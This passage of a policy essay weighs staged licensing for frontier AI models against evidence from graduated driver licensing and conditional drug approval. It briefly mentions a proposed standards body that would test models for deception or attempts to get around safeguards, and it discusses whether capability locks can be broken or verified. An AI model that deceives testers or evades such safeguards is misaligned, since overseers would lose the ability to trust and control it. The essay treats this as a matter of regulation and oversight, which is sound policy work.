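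Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticism of rules aimed at models raises further problems for staged licenses. Many models do better on a task when they have more computing time, and dozens of small models working together may be as dangerous as one large one. A license would therefore have to say how much computing time it allows and what else the company may connect to the model. They also warn that rules triggered by dangerous properties give developers a reason not to look for them. If a company would lose the right to enable a capability by finding that its model can write attack code, it gains by not checking. A regulator can remove this incentive by keeping the capability locked until the developer has tested for it.

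Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that the main job of regulation at present may be to help officials and the public understand the risks. This view supports disclosure, which is inexpensive and produces information that every other policy depends on. But disclosure alone does not prevent a company from publishing an alarming report and releasing the model anyway.

Kapoor and colleagues offer the most ambitious alternative. They expect AI to transform society at a pace set more by people and organizations than by the technology. Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. The group now argues that highly capable models will remain widely available and that society needs a broad range of defenses. They consider resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, the most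 neglected of these. Repairing software faster, for example, protects a bank from an attacker whichever model the attacker used.

Their essay announces a research organization and discusses priorities more than licenses, but its premise matters here. If equally capable models are free to download within months, a lock on one company's model protects people only for those months. Supporters of staging can reply that defenders need that time, and that a lock is worth about as much as the defensive work people finish while it holds. A trusted access program, for example, could let banks find and repair their own flaws before everyone else got the same capability. Kapoor and colleagues themselves grant that slowing change can provide valuable time.

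### Staging run by companies

Developers already restrict their models and later lift restrictions without anyone's permission. They know their systems better than any official does, and they see at once when users find a new way around a safeguard. A company that hosts its own model can tighten a restriction within days, while an agency might need months to amend a rule. Smith, who favors licensing, concedes that officials know less, because expertise in machine learning is concentrated in companies and universities. He also thinks speed may be the most important quality in a regulator.

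Companies sometimes slow AI development or delay releases when no law requires it. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic recently postponed its frontier model releases and delayed part of its next model's training by six weeks. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. This resembles staging, but the thresholds would limit what companies build as well as what they release.

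In July 2026, Hassabis, the co-founder of the AI developer Google DeepMind, published the most developed plan for adding government testing, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposes a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American brokerage firms under federal oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would have to pay for top specialists and large amounts of computing power.

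The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were public. Models from startups and universities that scored below the thresholds would be exempt. Developers would voluntarily share frontier models with the body for up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test the models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and could also look for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter at first. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

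The plan quickly gained support. Peers, in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, counts Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among its backers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis broadly agreed on outside testing before release and on a body that could limit access to models it considered too dangerous. By then, fears about cyberattacks had led officials to improvise regulation twice in one summer, so companies had reason to prefer a settled procedure.

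But Hassabis's plan would do without permits only at first. Once the tests had proved effective and robust, frontier models would have to pass them before anyone could deploy them in the United States. The plan would then amount to full approval for a small class of models, with no provision for releasing a model with some capabilities locked. The regulation itself would come in stages, since the body would have to show that its tests work before they became mandatory. That is a sensible answer to Carpenter and Ezell's worry about immature tests, but Hassabis doesn't specify who would judge whether the tests work.

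The main objection to leaving companies in charge is that they lose revenue when they keep a capability locked, and a less careful rival may collect it. Even an executive who sincerely wants to be careful still has investors and competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can set off a race to the bottom. But he notes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he questions whether the industry should police itself.

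Amodei has reached a similar conclusion. VandeHei and Allen quote his November essay: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." The leading developers had signed a voluntary accord at the White House at the end of September to "self-police", but VandeHei and Allen write that by early December there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

Government testing is less useful than it seems if companies don't need a permit to deploy. An independent tester can catch a problem the developer missed, and publishing the result would embarrass a company that ignored it. But in Carpenter and Ezell's account, a regulator can insist on good tests largely because the company needs its approval. If the regulator can't withhold approval, a developer that dislikes a tester's methods can give the tester less access or time.

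A staged license could preserve much of the speed that companies value. The regulator could let a developer tighten any restriction immediately and require permission only for loosening one. Companies could then respond to emergencies without waiting for an official, and officials would review the decisions where a company's financial interest in release is strongest. Defenders of company staging would reply that officials also have bad incentives, since the public blames them for the accidents they permit but seldom for the benefits they delay. Requiring officials to decide by a deadline would reduce that problem but not eliminate it.

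### The questions that divide the positions

This disagreement is partly about values, particularly how much benefit people would give up to avoid a small chance of catastrophe. Much of the rest depends on questions that evidence can help answer.

- **Does restriction prevent harm or only delay it?** If new drivers, or new AI systems, make the same mistakes whenever restrictions end, stages only move the harm to a later date. Delay still has some value if defenses improve in the meantime, but the case for a license is much stronger if people are safer for good.

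- **Does the promised evidence arrive?** If companies don't finish the studies they owe after release, full approval gains, unless the permission expires by default.

- **Do stages teach enough?** A stage has to be large enough to reveal faults and small enough to limit the damage. Where no size does both, the regulator must rely on laboratory tests or take the risk.

- **Can developers lock one capability and leave the rest useful?** If locks are easy to break, company staging fails along with staged licenses, and the choice is between holding back the whole system and releasing it. If locks hold but also spoil legitimate work, opponents of licensing have a better case.

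- **Can an outsider verify a lock?** A lock may work perfectly well without any regulator being able to confirm it, or to check that the company still runs the version that passed. In that situation the company is in charge of the stages whatever the license says.

- **Who should decide when to unlock a capability?** The developer knows most and has the most to gain from a yes. A government agency is more independent but may lack expertise, and an industry-funded body could have the experts and still depend on the companies it judges. How such bodies have behaved in other fields is a matter of record, but how much power an unelected regulator should have over a widely used technology is also a political choice.

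## Does restricting new drivers reduce crashes or postpone them?

New Zealand started the first full graduated driver licensing scheme in 1987, according to *Pathways linking car transport for young adults and the public health*, and American states followed from 1996. Researchers have therefore had time to study drivers after their restrictions end. If those drivers then have the crashes that the restrictions prevented a year or two earlier, the scheme has only postponed the harm.

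### The three licenses

Most schemes have the three stages that Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011) describe in *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*. A learner may drive only with a licensed adult in the car. A driver with an intermediate license may drive alone, but usually not late at night or with several young passengers, since both raise a new driver's risk. A full license removes these limits.

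*Examining the Safety Implications of Later Licensure* (Foss, Masten and Martell, 2014) describes the licensing rules in two states. In California, a 16-year-old had to hold a learner's permit for six months and complete 50 hours of supervised driving. For the next year, the driver could not drive unsupervised between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. or with a passenger under 20. North Carolina required a year as a learner, followed by six months with a 9 p.m. curfew and at most one passenger under 21. In both states, the restrictions ended early if the driver turned 18, and they never applied to people who started at 18 or later.

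So drivers mostly get a full license by waiting. They take a road test before they first drive alone, but when the curfew ends, no examiner checks that they can handle driving at night with several passengers. In the terms of a staged license, the unlock condition is a date, though some schemes also limit how many violations or crashes a driver may have before then.

Northern Ireland began the United Kingdom's first graduated licensing scheme on October 1, 2026, as Jervis reports in *Extra restrictions on young drivers as UK’s first graduated licence scheme launches*. Learners must spend at least six months in training and keep a logbook, according to 4ni's *Assembly Approves Graduated Driver Licensing For October Rollout* (2026). After passing the test, they display an "R" plate for two years, and those under 24 face limits on passengers between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. The scheme also abolishes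 the 45 mph limit for learners and new drivers. People who were already learning have until March 31, 2027, to pass under the old rules, according to 4ni's *Kimmins Meets St Colman’s Students Ahead Of Graduated Driver Licensing Launch* (2026). It will take years of crash records to tell whether the scheme works.

### Fewer crashes at 16

Russell and colleagues reviewed 34 studies for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. The studies covered schemes restricting new drivers in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia. Researchers compared crashes in a whole state or province before and after a scheme began, or compared places with and without one. None of the studies was an experiment, so anything else that changed at the same time could distort the result.

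The review allows for such changes by subtracting the trend among older drivers, whom the schemes did not affect. In one study, crashes among 16-year-olds fell by 34%, from 387 to 256 per 10,000 people. Crashes among people aged 25 and over fell by 13% in the same period, so the review attributes the remaining 21 percentage points to the scheme.

Counted this way, the median fall in crashes per 16-year-old was 11% in the first year and 15.5% in later years. (The review's abstract gives 15.5% as the first-year figure, but its detailed results do not.) For crashes that injured or killed someone, the falls were 27.5% in the first year and 21% later. Among teenagers as a whole, crashes fell by only 5.5% in the first year and 9.5% later.

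Newer reviews add little. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, a 2022 overview of reviews, found that the reviews of these laws included no randomized trials, and its newest review of graduated licensing was the one by Russell and colleagues. *Interventions to Prevent Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents* pooled five studies and estimated that crashes fell by 19%, but rated the evidence as low quality. Davis (2024), in *Graduated Driver Licensing*, a one-page summary for Scottish policymakers, gives a typical reduction of 20–40%.

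Much of this spread arises because studies count different people. The reductions in crashes are larger for 16-year-olds than for all teenagers. They are also larger per person than per licensed driver, because a scheme that delays licenses leaves fewer 16-year-olds driving alone.

Findings also depend on statistical methods. California DMV (2003), an evaluation by the state's motor vehicle agency, examined monthly crash rates for 15- to 17-year-olds and found no overall reduction after the 1998 law. A later team found that crashes causing injury or death fell by 23% among 16-year-old drivers over 66 months. That team argued that the agency's model was too restrictive and handled seasonal swings badly, according to HealthDay's *Teen Crashes Drop After Calif. Graduated License Law*.

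### More crashes at 18?

A scheme that covers only people under 18 could postpone crashes until drivers turn 18. Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) looked for this in every American state, using quarterly data on fatal crashes from 1986 to 2007, in *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers*. They compared periods when a state restricted both night driving and passengers with periods when it had neither restriction.

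| Age of driver | Change in fatal crashes per head under stronger schemes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | −26% | −35% to −16% |
| 17 | −9% | −17% to +1% |
| 18 | +12% | +1% to +23% |
| 19 | +5% | −2% to +13% |
| 16–19 together | −3% | −8% to +3% |

The last row is the most difficult for supporters of these schemes, because across all four ages the study could not distinguish the effect from zero. The schemes were associated with 1,348 fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers and 1,086 more among 18-year-olds, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Teen driver restrictions a mixed bag*. The increase at 18 offsets about four-fifths of the decrease at 16.

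Later studies have mostly not confirmed the rise. Foss and colleagues cite four studies from 2013 and 2014 that generally found neither more crashes among 18-year-olds nor a notable increase in the number getting licenses at that age. After a 2007 law, crashes fell by 37% among drivers aged 16–17, 25% among those aged 18–20 and 15% among those aged 25–29, according to *Description of Various Factors Contributing to Traffic Accidents in Youth*. If the law had only postponed crashes, they should not have fallen more at 18–20 than at 25–29.

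Foss and colleagues also tested the idea by following 517,440 new drivers in California and 1,135,628 in North Carolina for up to three years from the day they could first drive alone. In both states, people who started at 18 under the new system generally crashed no more often than people who started at 16 or 17. The exception was injury crashes in California, where people who started at 18 had the highest rate in the first months, as they had before the new system.

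This does not quite refute the JAMA result, because the earlier study counted crashes per head of population and the later one counted crashes per new driver. If more people start driving at 18, crashes at 18 go up even if each new driver is as safe as before. In North Carolina, 7% of new drivers got their license at 18 before the scheme and 12% afterward, while the share starting at 16 fell from 47% to 36%. Population growth and immigration could explain some of that shift.

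It is doubtful that teenagers wait in order to avoid the rules. Foss and colleagues report that young people rarely named the licensing rules as a reason for delay in a national survey, *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* (Tefft, Williams and Grabowski, 2014). But a scheme can make people start later even if nobody plans it, because a mandatory six-month permit period itself delays them. KBIA, a public radio station, quotes Masten as saying that, as a result, "we have more novices on the road at 18."

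### Less driving, later starts, maturity or learning

There are four explanations for the fall at 16, and they have different implications for what happens later.

The simplest explanation for a drop in crashes is that restricted teenagers drive less. A boy who stays home at midnight at 16 doesn't make an extra midnight drive at 18 to compensate, so the crash he might have had is prevented. Driving less postpones crashes only if the lost practice makes him a worse driver later.

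The second explanation, later licensing, is more mixed. Someone who starts at 17½ instead of 16 skips a year and a half of risk but still goes through the dangerous first months. In North Carolina before the scheme, 14.1% of those who started at 16 crashed within six months. Of those who stayed crash-free for two and a half years, only about 6% crashed in the following six months. Some of that difference arises because the worst drivers had already crashed and so were no longer in the crash-free group, but the pattern is strong at every age.

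The third explanation is that those dangerous months may do less damage if the driver is older. In California before the scheme, people who had started driving alone at 16 were crashing six months later at 2.8 times the rate of people who had started between 25 and 54. The figure was 2.4 for those who had started at 18 and 1.9 for those who had started at 20. All had been driving alone for the same length of time, so experience can't account for the difference. However, Foss and colleagues warn that people who start late may be more cautious or have less access to a car, so the figures don't prove that making a 16-year-old wait would have the same effect.

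The last explanation is that drivers learn more under supervision and keep the skill afterward. The schemes' designers hoped for this, but it is the hardest explanation to demonstrate.

In *The association of graduated driver licensing with miles driven*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2015) came closest to separating the effect of driving less from that of driving more safely. They combined records of fatal crashes with national travel surveys from three periods between 1995 and 2009 to compare teenagers subject to graduated licensing laws with those who were not.

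| Age | Fatal crashes per person | Miles driven | Fatal crashes per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −37% | −21% | −17% |
| 17 | −17% | −20% | +3% |
| 18 | −7% | −8% | +1% |

About half the fall in crashes at 16 came from less driving and half from fewer crashes per mile. Restrictions can lower crashes per mile without improving anyone's skill, because they remove the most dangerous driving, such as trips at midnight with friends. If drivers had also learned more, the benefit should last to 17 and 18. The estimates show no benefit at those ages, but they are imprecise. The interval for crashes per mile at 18 runs from 16% fewer to 23% more, which doesn't rule out a modest lasting benefit. The interval for crashes per person at 18 is just as wide and includes the 12% rise that Masten and colleagues found.

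A different approach is to follow the same drivers past the end of the restrictions. The North Carolina records allow this. The table gives the percentage of new drivers who had crashed at least once by each point:

| Months since first driving alone | 6 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started at 16, before the scheme | 14.1 | 22.7 | 35.0 | 43.2 |
| Started at 16, under the scheme | 12.3 | 20.6 | 32.2 | 39.7 |
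| Started at 25–54, before the scheme | 5.8 | 10.1 | 16.8 | 22.4 |
| Started at 25–54, after it began | 5.3 | 9.5 | 15.9 | 20.5 |

The restrictions lasted six months. If they had only postponed crashes, the gap between the first two rows should have narrowed afterward, but it grew from 1.8 points to 3.5. However, the crash rate of older beginners (bottom two rows), who never faced the restrictions, fell by the same proportion over three years, about 8%. Perhaps safer roads or changes in reporting explain both declines.

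Foss and colleagues estimate that 16-year-olds under the scheme had a crash rate a steady 10% lower than their predecessors throughout. Correcting for the trend among older beginners changes the estimate to 6% lower at six months and 10% higher at three years, which would suggest that the scheme postponed crashes. But the researchers distrust this correction because older beginners improve with experience at a different pace and immigration changed the makeup of that group. California's figures are somewhat more encouraging. The three-year figure for those who started at 16 fell from 31.5% to 30.8%, while the figure for older beginners rose.

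The uncorrected records, then, don't show most of the feared later catch-up in crashes, but they don't show much lasting skill either. *Promoting transportation safety in adolescence*, the plan for a trial of a parent-teenager program, describes graduated licensing as working "primarily by delaying licensure and restricting crash opportunity." *Variation in Young Driver Training Requirements by State* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2024) attributes about 75% of crashes among young novices to driver error, especially failure to spot and respond to hazards. Teenagers aged 16 to 19 still have about three times the fatal crash rate per mile of drivers aged 20 and over, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

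There is some weak evidence that drivers learn under graduated licensing. Russell and colleagues report that, among 21-year-olds in fatal crashes in Georgia, a history of speeding convictions was 61% less common in 2002, after the scheme began, than in 1997. But convictions also depend on how much people drive and how strictly the police enforce the law. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) studied 136,643 people aged 16 to 24. Applicants under 18, who had to complete training as well as the graduated stages, did better on the license exam than older applicants, who were exempt. The training may explain the difference, and better exam results don't necessarily mean fewer crashes.

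A randomized trial could answer more of this question. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* describes one in Pennsylvania that will assign 999 learners to professional on-road lessons, online hazard training or an unrelated course, then track their crash risk for six months after they get their licenses. Since all three groups face the same restrictions, any difference in crash risk should come from the training.

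A smaller change, adding parent training to in-car feedback, has already reduced risky driving in a trial. In *In-Vehicle Feedback With or Without Parent Communication Training and Teenage Driving Behaviors*, teenagers in the control group had 101 risky driving events per 1,000 miles. Feedback from a device in the car made no improvement by itself (106 events), but the rate was 78 when parents also learned how to talk about the feedback. Risky events are not crashes, but counting them per mile measures how people drive and not just how much.

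Under some schemes, teenagers also can't avoid the restrictions by waiting until 18. New Jersey applies its full process to older beginners. *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* (Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues, 2018) studied Queensland, where the scheme typically covers everyone who applies before 25. Studies in such places can separate the effect of the stages from the effect of teenagers starting late to avoid them, but they still can't show whether drivers improve through practice or through getting older.

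### Which restrictions help, and do drivers obey them?

Night curfews have the clearest effect. In the studies that Russell and colleagues reviewed, nighttime crashes per 16-year-old fell by a median of 43.5% in the first year and 58% later, compared with 26% and 29% for all crashes. None of these figures is adjusted for the trend among older drivers. Even the California DMV's skeptical evaluation linked the curfew to a fall in total crashes, though of only 0.44%. Some of the nighttime drop must come from fewer 16-year-olds having licenses, but that would also reduce daytime crashes.

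Limits on passengers also seem to help. The California team that disputed the agency's findings counted 38% fewer crashes in which a 16-year-old driver's teenage passengers were hurt. States usually adopt several rules at once, so it is harder to say how much each one adds. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* (McCartt et al., 2010) compared whole packages of rules. Fatal crash rates at ages 15–17 were 30% lower under laws that the Insurance Institute rated good, and 11% lower under laws it rated fair, than under laws it rated poor. Rates were also lower where states made teenagers wait longer for a permit or license.

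An earlier national study found a 21% reduction in 16-year-olds' fatal crashes under schemes with six or seven components, as ScienceBlog reported in *Graduated driver licensing reduces fatal crashes by 11 percent*. The study found no reduction among drivers in their twenties, so a general improvement in road safety is a less likely explanation. But states with the strictest laws may also police their roads better, and neither comparison can fully rule that out.

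A restriction only works if people obey it, and the police can't easily tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old through a windshield. The studies in the Cochrane review included too little information about enforcement for Russell and colleagues to judge its effect. The review describes one scheme in which injuries to the teenage passengers of 16-year-old drivers fell by 3% per licensed driver in the first year and by 23% in the second. The original researchers took this as a sign that drivers were following the passenger rule, although the evidence is indirect.

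In 2010, New Jersey began requiring young drivers with restricted licenses to put reflective decals on their license plates to help police identify them. Studies of the state's records link the decals to fewer crashes among those drivers. Northern Ireland's new blue "R" plates, described in nidirect's *Graduated Driver Licensing for newly qualified drivers* (2026), could help police in the same way.

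Teenagers can also avoid the scheme by driving without a license, and official license records don't show how many do. *Unlicensed driving among young drivers in North Carolina* addresses this by looking at drivers who were in two-vehicle crashes but did nothing to cause them. These drivers are roughly a random sample of everyone on the road, so the share who never had a license is an estimate of how common unlicensed driving is.

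### What carries over to AI

Limiting exposure carries over well to AI deployments. A coding agent that can't deploy changes can't take down a bank's payment system by deploying a faulty one, however many faults the agent has. The harm avoided while a capability is locked doesn't have to occur later, just as a crash avoided by not driving at midnight doesn't. A model also doesn't lose skill from lack of practice, which is the main way restrictions could backfire on teenagers.

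Teenagers who spend a year under a curfew also grow a year older, and this may account for a good part of the benefit of the restrictions. An AI model's weights and faults stay the same over that year unless the developer changes them. Meanwhile, the developer can find and fix faults, customers can learn which answers to distrust, and security teams can repair their own systems. But none of this happens just because time passes, so a license that unlocks a capability after twelve months would copy the part of driver licensing that is least likely to work for software.

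A clean record under restrictions is also weak evidence about the restricted activity. If a curfew kept a driver off the road at night, a year without a crash doesn't show how well they drive after dark. Similarly, a year in which the agent only read code provides little evidence of how it would behave with access to live servers. Driver licensing addresses this in the learner stage, when a teenager can drive after dark with an adult in the next seat. The equivalent for the agent is the proposing stage, when the engineers' corrections provide evidence about the task that is still locked.

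The biggest difference is that new drivers have separate faults, while every copy of a model has the same ones. Suppose each of 10,000 new drivers has a 1% chance of having some dangerous fault. About 100 of them will have it, almost certainly between 70 and 130. If a model has the same 1% chance and runs as 10,000 copies, the expected number of dangerous copies is still 100, but the real number will be either zero or 10,000. A state can accept a steady number of crashes from new drivers and plan hospital capacity for them. With a model, a regulator may see years of excellent results before all the copies fail at once.

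Letting only a few teenagers drive at night would reduce crashes roughly in proportion. Running only a few copies of a new model also keeps a shared fault from reaching everyone before someone notices it, which is a reason to keep widening access gradually even after the developer has met the unlock condition. Because the copies share faults, though, an incident in one hospital or bank is evidence about all of them, and one repair can reach every copy, whereas what one 16-year-old learns from a crash does not help other new drivers.

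But pooled evidence helps only while the model stays the same. Foss and colleagues needed to follow the same drivers for three years, but a developer may replace a model before its record is informative.

On the argument over 18-year-olds, Masten said in the Los Angeles Times that "we need to ask what is going on with all teens." The same concern applies to AI. If a staged license covers only large developers, or only models that a company hosts, customers who want a locked capability may go to a supplier outside the scheme. The licensed systems would then have a good safety record while the harm occurred elsewhere.

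### Data that would separate prevention from delay

A regulator would need to measure harm per use, the equivalent of crashes per mile. Locking a capability for most customers reduces total incidents simply because fewer people use it. The rate per 100,000 tasks shows whether the remaining use has become safer. The regulator should break that rate down by type of task, because a stage that allows only easy tasks will look safe, just as driving only at noon does.

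The count of incidents also has to continue after a restricted capability is enabled, for at least as long as the restriction lasted, because data from the restricted period alone can't show whether a staged license prevented incidents or postponed them.

Software also allows an experiment that would be very hard to run with teenagers. Take 200 firms that qualify for the stage in which the coding agent puts changes live. The regulator picks 100 at random to start in January and makes the other 100 wait until July. Suppose the first group suffers 40 serious errors per 100,000 changes from January to June and 15 from July to December. (All these numbers are invented.)

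If the second group has 40 errors per 100,000 in its first six months, the wait only postponed the harm, apparently because each firm has to learn from its own mistakes whenever it begins. If the second group has 15, the wait prevented harm, most likely because the developer fixed the faults that the first group ran into. A rate in between would mean that the wait prevented some of the harm and postponed the rest. The developer would have to record every change to the model so that the regulator could tell whether a repair or a completely new model made the difference.

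The second result would still not show that waiting works by itself, because the later firms would have benefited from the risk the earlier ones took. If all 200 had waited until July, the developer might not have known what to fix, and all of them might have started at an error rate of 40. To find out, a regulator could lock a similar capability for every customer for six months, allow only supervised tests during that time, and see whether the error rate after the unlock is closer to 40 or to 15.

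Comparing the two groups of customers isn't enough to measure harm to outsiders, such as harm from cyberattacks, because the victims may have no connection to either group. The regulator would need to count attacks across the whole economy and find out which models the attackers used, including models that never had a license.

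## Does the promised evidence arrive after conditional drug approval?

A new driver's curfew ends on a set date, regardless of what the driver has learned. Conditional drug approval is stricter, because a company can lose its approval if the confirmatory study fails. The United States has approved drugs this way since 1992, long enough to see how companies behave when they can already sell a drug but still have to provide the promised evidence.

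### Selling a drug before the proof is in

The American system is called accelerated approval. A drug qualifies if it treats a serious or life-threatening disease and offers a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The company tests the drug on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for benefit to patients. In cancer trials this is often the response rate (the share of patients whose tumors shrink) or progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies). Tumors can shrink within weeks, while a trial may need years to show that patients live longer.

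The FDA can grant a drug accelerated approval if its effect on a surrogate measure is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The health department's inspector general explains in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (HHS OIG, 2022) that the company and the agency agree on a timetable for the confirmatory study, which usually runs while the drug is on sale. If the study succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If it fails, the company can give up the approval, or the FDA can start proceedings to withdraw it.

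Each approval covers one use of a drug, so a drug can lose approval for one use and keep it for others. On September 30, 2026, the FDA withdrew its accelerated approval of Zepzelca for people whose small cell lung cancer had grown during or after chemotherapy, because a confirmatory trial had not shown longer survival. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that the company may still sell the drug as a maintenance treatment for the same disease.

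Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) note in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* that the trials behind accelerated approvals tend to be small and often have no control group. Without one, nobody can tell how long the patients would have lived on another treatment. For 24 uses that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2013, the median trial before approval had 132 participants.

The European Union's conditional marketing authorization also lets a company sell a drug before finishing its studies, but the authorization lasts only one year and the company must apply to renew it. The regulator reviews each application but can keep renewing while the studies run, so the yearly deadline doesn't force the company to produce results.

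Japan has a stricter rule for regenerative products, which contain living cells or carry genes into the body. Under the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Guidance for Conditional and Time-Limited Approval for Regenerative Medical Products* (2024), the product must vary from batch to batch, as living cells do, its early trials must predict that it works, and its side effects must not outweigh its value. The ministry then grants approval for up to seven years, within which the company must apply again for full approval. The early standard is deliberately loose. The guidance's tables of trial sizes use a 10% significance level instead of the usual 5%, so more ineffective products will pass by chance.

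| | Length of the permission | Default rule if the evidence never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | No end date | Permission continues until the company gives it up or the FDA withdraws it |
| **European Union** | One year, renewable | Permission expires unless the regulator renews it |
| **Japan** (regenerative products) | Up to seven years at first | Permission expires, though the ministry can extend the term |

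China also approves cancer drugs conditionally. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* urges the Chinese regulator to set up a mature procedure for withdrawing these approvals as soon as possible. Without one, a company risks little by ignoring its obligations.

### Late and unfinished studies

Most accelerated approvals in the United States are eventually converted to full approval or withdrawn. Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group, counted 344 accelerated approvals across all diseases. The FDA had converted 189 of them (about 55%) to full approval, 45 had ended in withdrawal, and 110 were still awaiting a decision. Many of those 110 are recent, so the count doesn't show how many companies are behind on their studies.

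The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found that, of 278 drug applications the FDA had conditionally approved by the end of 2021, 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its original planned completion date. Four of the 35 had trials that were between five and nearly twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials.

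The count of 35 late applications out of 278 covers a single day, so it misses every study that finished late before then. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, Deshmukh and colleagues (2023) found that about half of confirmatory studies were late. The problem has also continued despite several rounds of criticism. In September 2026, *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) found that many of the studies the FDA had ordered after approving drugs and medical devices were behind schedule or overdue.

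Some delay is nobody's fault, since a trial that needs 500 patients with a rare cancer may take years to find them. But early approval itself makes recruitment harder, because a patient who can get the drug from a doctor has little reason to join a trial that might assign them a placebo.

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that companies completed studies sooner when they had started them before the approval, and when the drug proved beneficial. Drugs that lengthened survival reached full approval in a median of about 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 years for the rest. This could be because companies hurry when they expect good results, or because a large benefit shows up in the data sooner than a small one.

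### Studies that measure the wrong thing

A company can finish its study on time without settling whether the drug helps patients live longer. The FDA reviewed 93 cancer drug uses that it had conditionally approved between 1992 and May 2017. Companies had met their obligations for 51 of them in a median of 3.4 years, according to RAPS. Gyawali and colleagues (2019) examined what the confirmatory trials for the same 93 uses had measured. *FDA Should Reassess Postmarket Trials for Cancer Drugs Approved via Accelerated Pathway* (Brennan, 2019) reports that only a fifth had shown that patients lived longer.

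The Hospitalist reports that trials for 19 uses showed longer survival, 19 showed improvement on the same surrogate as the original trial, and 20 showed improvement on a different surrogate. So two-thirds of the 58 positive results came from surrogates. A second trial on the same surrogate makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke. But if doctors weren't sure that shrinking a tumor would help patients live longer, more evidence that the drug shrinks tumors doesn't resolve that doubt.

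Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, repeated the exercise with newer drugs and counted better quality of life as a benefit too. They followed 46 uses that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2017, each for more than five years. Hayes (2024), in *Study*, gives the details for the converted approvals:

| Outcome after more than five years | Number of uses |
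|---|---|
| Full approval, with longer survival and better quality of life | 7 |
| Full approval, with longer survival only | 7 |
| Full approval, with better quality of life only | 6 |
| Full approval, with neither | 9 |
| Withdrawn | 10 |
| Still waiting | 7 |

The drugs had a proven benefit for patients in 20 of the 46 cases. Nearly a third of the drugs that received full approval had not been shown to help patients live longer or better. The standard for full approval may also be falling. Hayes reports that none of the 28 conversions to full approval between 2013 and 2020 relied on response rates, but 7 of the 19 between 2021 and 2023 did.

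A drug may still be useful even if it hasn't been proven to extend survival. Patients in the control group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which can hide a real difference in survival. Some patients also value extra months before their disease gets worse, even if they don't live longer overall. These are reasons to choose a good measure before the trial starts, but they don't justify approving a drug based on a weak surrogate and then accepting the same surrogate as confirmation.

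Trial design doesn't improve much after approval either. For the 24 uses that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2013, 12 of the 30 trials before approval were randomized, compared with 10 of the 18 confirmatory studies with published results. Chance could explain the difference.

Craven (2025) reports in *Study* that most of the main trials behind 50 accelerated approvals for diseases other than cancer also used surrogates. *Addressing Efficacy Uncertainties in Expedited Programs for Gene Therapy Products* describes a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease that won approval because patients' muscles produced a shortened version of a missing protein. Producing the protein does not prove that it makes the muscles stronger. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by accepting test scores, or agreement with physicians, as proof that a system is safe in use.

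### Drugs that fail and stay on sale

Sometimes the right study is completed, but the regulator or the company doesn't act on the result. *Regulatory and clinical consequences of negative confirmatory trials* (Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim, 2021) found 18 uses of cancer drugs for which the confirmatory trial had failed or the company had never completed it. By July 2021, companies had voluntarily withdrawn 11, the FDA had revoked one over the maker's objection, and six remained approved. The voluntary withdrawals came a median of 1.6 years after the bad result.

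The FDA had even granted two of the six regular approval. Bevacizumab, for a type of brain cancer, improved neither survival nor quality of life in its confirmatory trial, but the FDA accepted an improvement in progression-free survival. The nivolumab decision is easier to defend because, although the drug failed its required trial in melanoma, the FDA relied on other trials in which it had succeeded. For the remaining four, outside advisers to the FDA voted to keep the approval until another trial was complete. One failed trial can mislead, so waiting isn't always wrong, but each extra trial gives the company more years of sales.

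Withdrawal also doesn't always change what doctors do. Gyawali and colleagues found that the leading American cancer guidelines sometimes kept recommending a drug for a use after its approval for that use had ended. Medicare consults those guidelines when it decides what to pay for.

### Makena

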